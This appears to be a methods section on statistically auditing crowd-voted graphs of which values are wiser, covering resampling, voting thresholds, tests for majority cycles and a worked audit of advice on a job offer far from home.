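If two groups each have a single endpoint and the endpoints differ, a conflict between the groups may explain the multiple endpoints in the combined graph. If each group has the same multiple endpoints, a conflict between those groups cannot explain them. The trial's organisers recruited people by age, sex and political affiliation, so they could compare these groups without guessing who might disagree.

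But they would need many more votes. Splitting the participants in half leaves about seven votes per edge in each half. With 60% support, seven votes give the wrong majority 29% of the time, so two groups with identical opinions would point an edge in opposite directions 41% of the time.

An auditor can check a difference between groups by shuffling the group labels at random many times and counting how often a gap at least as large appears. Suppose 60 people split 33 to 27 on a pair, and we divide them at random into two groups of 30. The groups' support for the winning value will differ by 30 percentage points or more about 4% of the time. If we try 20 unrelated ways of dividing the same people, the chance of finding at least one such gap is more than half. So a division that someone thought of after seeing the votes is only a hypothesis, and testing it requires new participants.

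Groups that a computer finds in the votes need even more caution. *Extracting preference relations from data* uses people's paired choices to group them around consistent rankings, but its method assumes that everyone has answered every pair. Sorting people by their votes will also produce groups that disagree even if the votes are mostly noise. The auditor can form the groups from half of the pairs and check whether they also disagree on the other half, provided each person has answered enough questions in both.

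### Resampling and thresholds

Resampling estimates how much the graph depends on who happened to take part. If there are 500 participants, the auditor draws 500 at random, allowing repeats, and rebuilds the graph from their votes. The auditor repeats this several thousand times and reports the share of rebuilt graphs in which each endpoint and each cycle appears. The auditor should include all the answers from each person drawn, because one person's answers may be related. Repeating the sweep of PageRank's damping factor on each rebuilt graph also shows whether the top value is stable.

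If people's answers on the three pairs were unrelated, the cycle in the earlier example with 40 voters would reappear in only about 55% of the draws.

Resampling can make weak evidence look secure. If only three people judged a pair and all of them agreed, every draw that includes any of them will give the same direction. One solution is to add an imaginary vote to each side, then draw the level of support in the wider population from the range consistent with the votes. For three votes to none, this gives a 6% chance that the wider majority goes the other way. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans*, a study of a worm's choices between odours, used a similar procedure. For each set of three odours, the researchers drew 10,000 combinations of preferences from the range consistent with their measurements and counted how many were circular.

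If a value is an endpoint only because a question was never asked, it will be an endpoint in nearly every draw, since there are no votes that could give it an outgoing edge. A high score therefore shows that a similar group of people answering the same questions would probably produce the same endpoint, but not that the divergence is genuine.

Varying the threshold, the share of votes an edge needs, helps check whether the endpoints depend on the rule the graph's makers chose. Raising it only removes edges, so the number of endpoints can never fall. The number therefore matters less than whether the same endpoints persist over a wide range of thresholds. An endpoint that appears only at thresholds between 66% and 68% probably depends on the choice of rule.

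With few votes, a strict threshold mostly replaces wrong edges with missing ones. Suppose true support is 60% and an edge needs two thirds of 15 votes. The correct edge then appears 40% of the time, the reverse edge 3%, and no edge 56%. The auditor should therefore vary the minimum number of votes as well, and keep pairs with too few votes separate from pairs on which people disagreed.

### Formal tests of a cycle

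A majority cycle is real, in one sense, if it would return when the whole population voted. This requires every edge to have a majority in its direction in that population. The auditor calculates a p-value for each edge, the chance of a result at least as lopsided in that direction if opinion were evenly split. The largest of these is the p-value for the cycle. In the example with 40 voters, X beat Z by only 21 votes to 18. If opinion were evenly split, X would get at least 21 of those 39 votes 37% of the time, so the votes are very weak evidence for a cycle in the wider population.

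If an auditor tests many cycles, some will appear by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% limit by the number of tests, so with 20 cycles each p-value must be at most 0.25%. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the cycles that pass. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. Every cycle up to the last one within its limit passes. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* controls this rate in its tests of transitivity. Cycles that share an edge tend to pass or fail together, so any that pass also need testing on fresh votes.

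If no individual judges in circles, the shares of people supporting each step of a three-value cycle add up to at most 2. This limit, known as the triangle inequality, can be used to test whether individuals judge in circles if random samples of people judge each edge. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, recommend this test over checking whether the majorities form an order, because majorities can form a cycle even when no individual does (Condorcet's paradox).

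Two examples adapted from Wasson and colleagues show how far the tests can differ. If each edge of a cycle has 60% support, the shares add up to 1.8, so everyone may be consistent. If instead everyone judges Y wiser than X and Z wiser than Y, but half judge X wiser than Z, there is no majority cycle because the last pair is tied. Yet the shares add up to 2.5, and half the people have judged in a circle.

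Sampling error can also push a total over the limit. The earlier shares of 80%, 75% and 70% add up to 2.25, which is above the limit of 2. But if the true total were exactly 2, samples of 20 people per edge would still give a total this high about 11% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for samples of 100.

For up to five values, checking every set of three is enough. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* ran this test on five items at a time, with up to 15 choices for each of the ten pairs. Larger sets have further constraints, and *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) notes that the full list is known only for small numbers of options. Wasson and colleagues avoided the problem by listing all 5,040 possible orders of their seven principles and checking whether any mixture of them could produce the observed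 choices. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) offers a statistical test for related problems whose constraints nobody can write out. Nobody could list every order of 85 values, so an auditor should test only the values in the suspected cycle.

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objects that tests on pooled shares can completely miss circular judgments. Suppose a third of people judge in one circle, a third in the opposite circle, and a third hold a consistent ranking. Every majority then agrees with that ranking by two to one, and the triangle inequality holds, even though two thirds of people judged in circles.

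Birnbaum's solution is to ask each person every question twice. If people give the wrong answer to a question with probability e, they will answer it differently the second time with probability 2e(1 − e). So if 32% of people change their answer, e is 20%, assuming it is below 50%. With that error rate on all three pairs, a consistent person would give circular answers 16% of the time but repeat the same circle only 1.7% of the time. A circle that many people repeat is therefore hard to explain as error.

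Birnbaum applied this idea to 100 people's choices between gambles. In the set with the strongest evidence, 26 people repeated the same circular pattern of choices. Across all 11 sets, the model estimated that an average of 18% of people truly had circular preferences in that direction. The original researchers had designed the gambles to produce circular choices, so this figure is weak evidence of how often people judge values in circles.

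The method assumes that people keep the same view between rounds and that their errors are independent. In that strongest set, 33 people chose in a circle only in the first round and 13 only in the second, possibly because they had ranked the gambles in between. Regenwetter and colleagues add that such models can need high error rates and may count indecision between two options as repeated mistakes. Birnbaum replies that Regenwetter and colleagues' tests assume repeated choices are independent, which other experiments contradict. Repeating the questions is useful on either view, and testing for a three-value cycle twice takes only six answers per person.

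Counting circular triples is less informative. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* proposes an "intransitivity ratio" as one measure of a ranking's quality. But Regenwetter and colleagues point out that one set of choices can have more circular triples than another and still be closer to a consistent order.

### Narrower contexts and balancing values

People may split over which of two values is wiser because they imagine different situations. An auditor can ask voters what they had in mind, write narrower contexts from their answers, and ask the same people to compare the values again in each one. If many people switch sides between contexts, the broad context label caused at least part of the split. If people keep the same answer in every context, the disagreement is probably genuine.

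Asking again in several contexts also creates more chances for an edge to appear by luck. If people are evenly split, three new contexts with 15 votes each would produce at least one edge 66% of the time under a two-thirds rule. Narrow contexts therefore need as many votes as broad ones.

The last step is to show people on both sides a value that might balance theirs. Both sides may accept a card that is too vague to resolve the conflict, as can also happen with a cycle.

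One result from Klingefjord and colleagues may reflect this problem. They showed participants a mix of cards and asked which were wise to apply to the question each participant had chosen. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of those written for other questions. The researchers take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations, but the same result would appear if many cards were too broad to distinguish one situation from another. The software had also picked cards close to each participant's own value, which makes the result harder to interpret.

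A better test uses cases where the original values support different responses. People from each side read the new card and independently choose the response it supports. If they choose the same response, the card provides guidance. If each side interprets the card as supporting its old response, the edges are not evidence of convergence.

### Five causes and their signatures

| Cause | Cross-pair votes | Subgroup graphs | Stability under resampling | Response to a balancing value |
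|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed factions | Split, with the same people on each side | A different endpoint for each faction | Stable if the makers omit contested edges; a narrow majority may flip | At least one side rejects it, or each side reads it differently |
| Incomparable goods | Mostly "parallel" or "unsure" | The same separate endpoints in each group | Stable | People say it merely lists both goods, unless someone finds a real balance |
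| Unasked pairs | None | The same gap in each group | Stable until someone asks | Often unnecessary, because a direct comparison gives an edge |
| Voting error | Few votes or a narrow majority | Random differences | Unstable, except where a few voters all agree | No clear pattern until there are more votes |
| Mixed contexts | Split under the broad label, agreed under narrower ones | Similar, unless the groups imagine different situations | Stable while the label stays broad | Accepted in some situations and rejected in others |

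Of the five causes, opposed factions and incomparable goods are genuine divergence, and the other three are faults in the data. No single column distinguishes all five. For example, incomparable goods and unasked pairs look identical in the subgroup graphs and under resampling, and differ only in the cross-pair votes. Several causes may also affect the same pair of endpoints.

### A worked audit

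Suppose a graph's makers ask 60 people how an AI should advise a user who has a job offer far from home. At sign-up, the makers recorded that half had moved away from their home town as adults (movers) and half had not (stayers). Everyone judges the same four pairs drawn from five values, and an edge requires at least two thirds of the votes.

| Proposed edge | All | Movers | Stayers |
|---|---|---|---|
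| Proving oneself → growth | 52–8 | 27–3 | 25–5 |
| Proving oneself → adventure | 45–15 | 22–8 | 23–7 |
| Obligation → closeness | 50–10 | 24–6 | 26–4 |
| Closeness → growth | 33–27 | 27–3 | 6–24 |

The first three edges pass, so the published graph has three endpoints: growth, adventure and closeness. The raw majorities also include an edge from closeness to growth, which leaves only growth and adventure as endpoints. Voters split on one of the three pairs of published endpoints, and nobody judged the other two.

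The makers now ask the same 60 people about both directions of those two pairs. For adventure and growth, 49 people accept the move to growth and reject the move back, while the other 11 do the opposite. The graph therefore gains an edge from adventure to growth, and adventure is no longer an endpoint. For adventure and closeness, 43 people accept the move to closeness, but 41 accept the move to adventure. Either story alone would have produced an edge. The makers leave this pair undecided and exclude it from the remaining checks.

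Growth and closeness are now the only endpoints. Growth is the only endpoint in the movers' graph, and 25 of the 30 movers judged it wiser than adventure. The stayers' graph ends at closeness. 90% of movers favor growth over closeness, compared with 20% of stayers. This 70-point gap is far larger than random groups would show.

Resampling the 60 people and following every majority makes growth the only endpoint in about 74% of draws and closeness the only one in about 18%. The rest are ties, which leave both as endpoints. Under the two-thirds rule, both are endpoints in about 95% of draws. Cycles almost never appear. Growth and closeness remain the two endpoints at every threshold from just above 55% to 81%. Above that, the edge from adventure to growth disappears and adventure becomes an endpoint again.

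So far this looks like a conflict between two factions. But when the makers ask people what they had imagined, many movers describe a family that can manage without the user, while many stayers describe a relative who needs daily help. The makers ask every pair again in each situation. The other edges stay as they were, but the contested pair changes:

| Context | Growth wiser | Closeness wiser |
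|---|---|---|
| Nobody at home depends on the user | 50 (28 movers, 22 stayers) | 10 (2 movers, 8 stayers) |
| A relative needs the user's daily help | 26 (22 movers, 4 stayers) | 34 (8 movers, 26 stayers) |

In the first context, growth is now the only endpoint, with strong support in both groups. In the second, neither value reaches two thirds, and most movers and stayers still disagree.

For that context, the makers write a balancing card about deciding with the relative, attending to what help that person wants and who else could give it. Of the 26 people who favour growth, 21 judge the card wiser than growth, but only 13 of the 34 who favour closeness judge it wiser than closeness, so the two endpoints remain.

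A second card says to choose with care and attend to everything that matters. On the growth side, 24 of the 26 people judge it wiser, as do 31 of the 34 on the closeness side, which would give the graph a single endpoint. The makers then describe a mother who needs help with washing and dressing and does not want a stranger to do it, though a paid carer is available, and ask what the AI should advise under this card. In the growth group, 22 say the card supports taking the job, while 29 in the closeness group say it supports staying. The makers reject the card and record growth and closeness as a genuine divergence in this context, along with both cards they tried.
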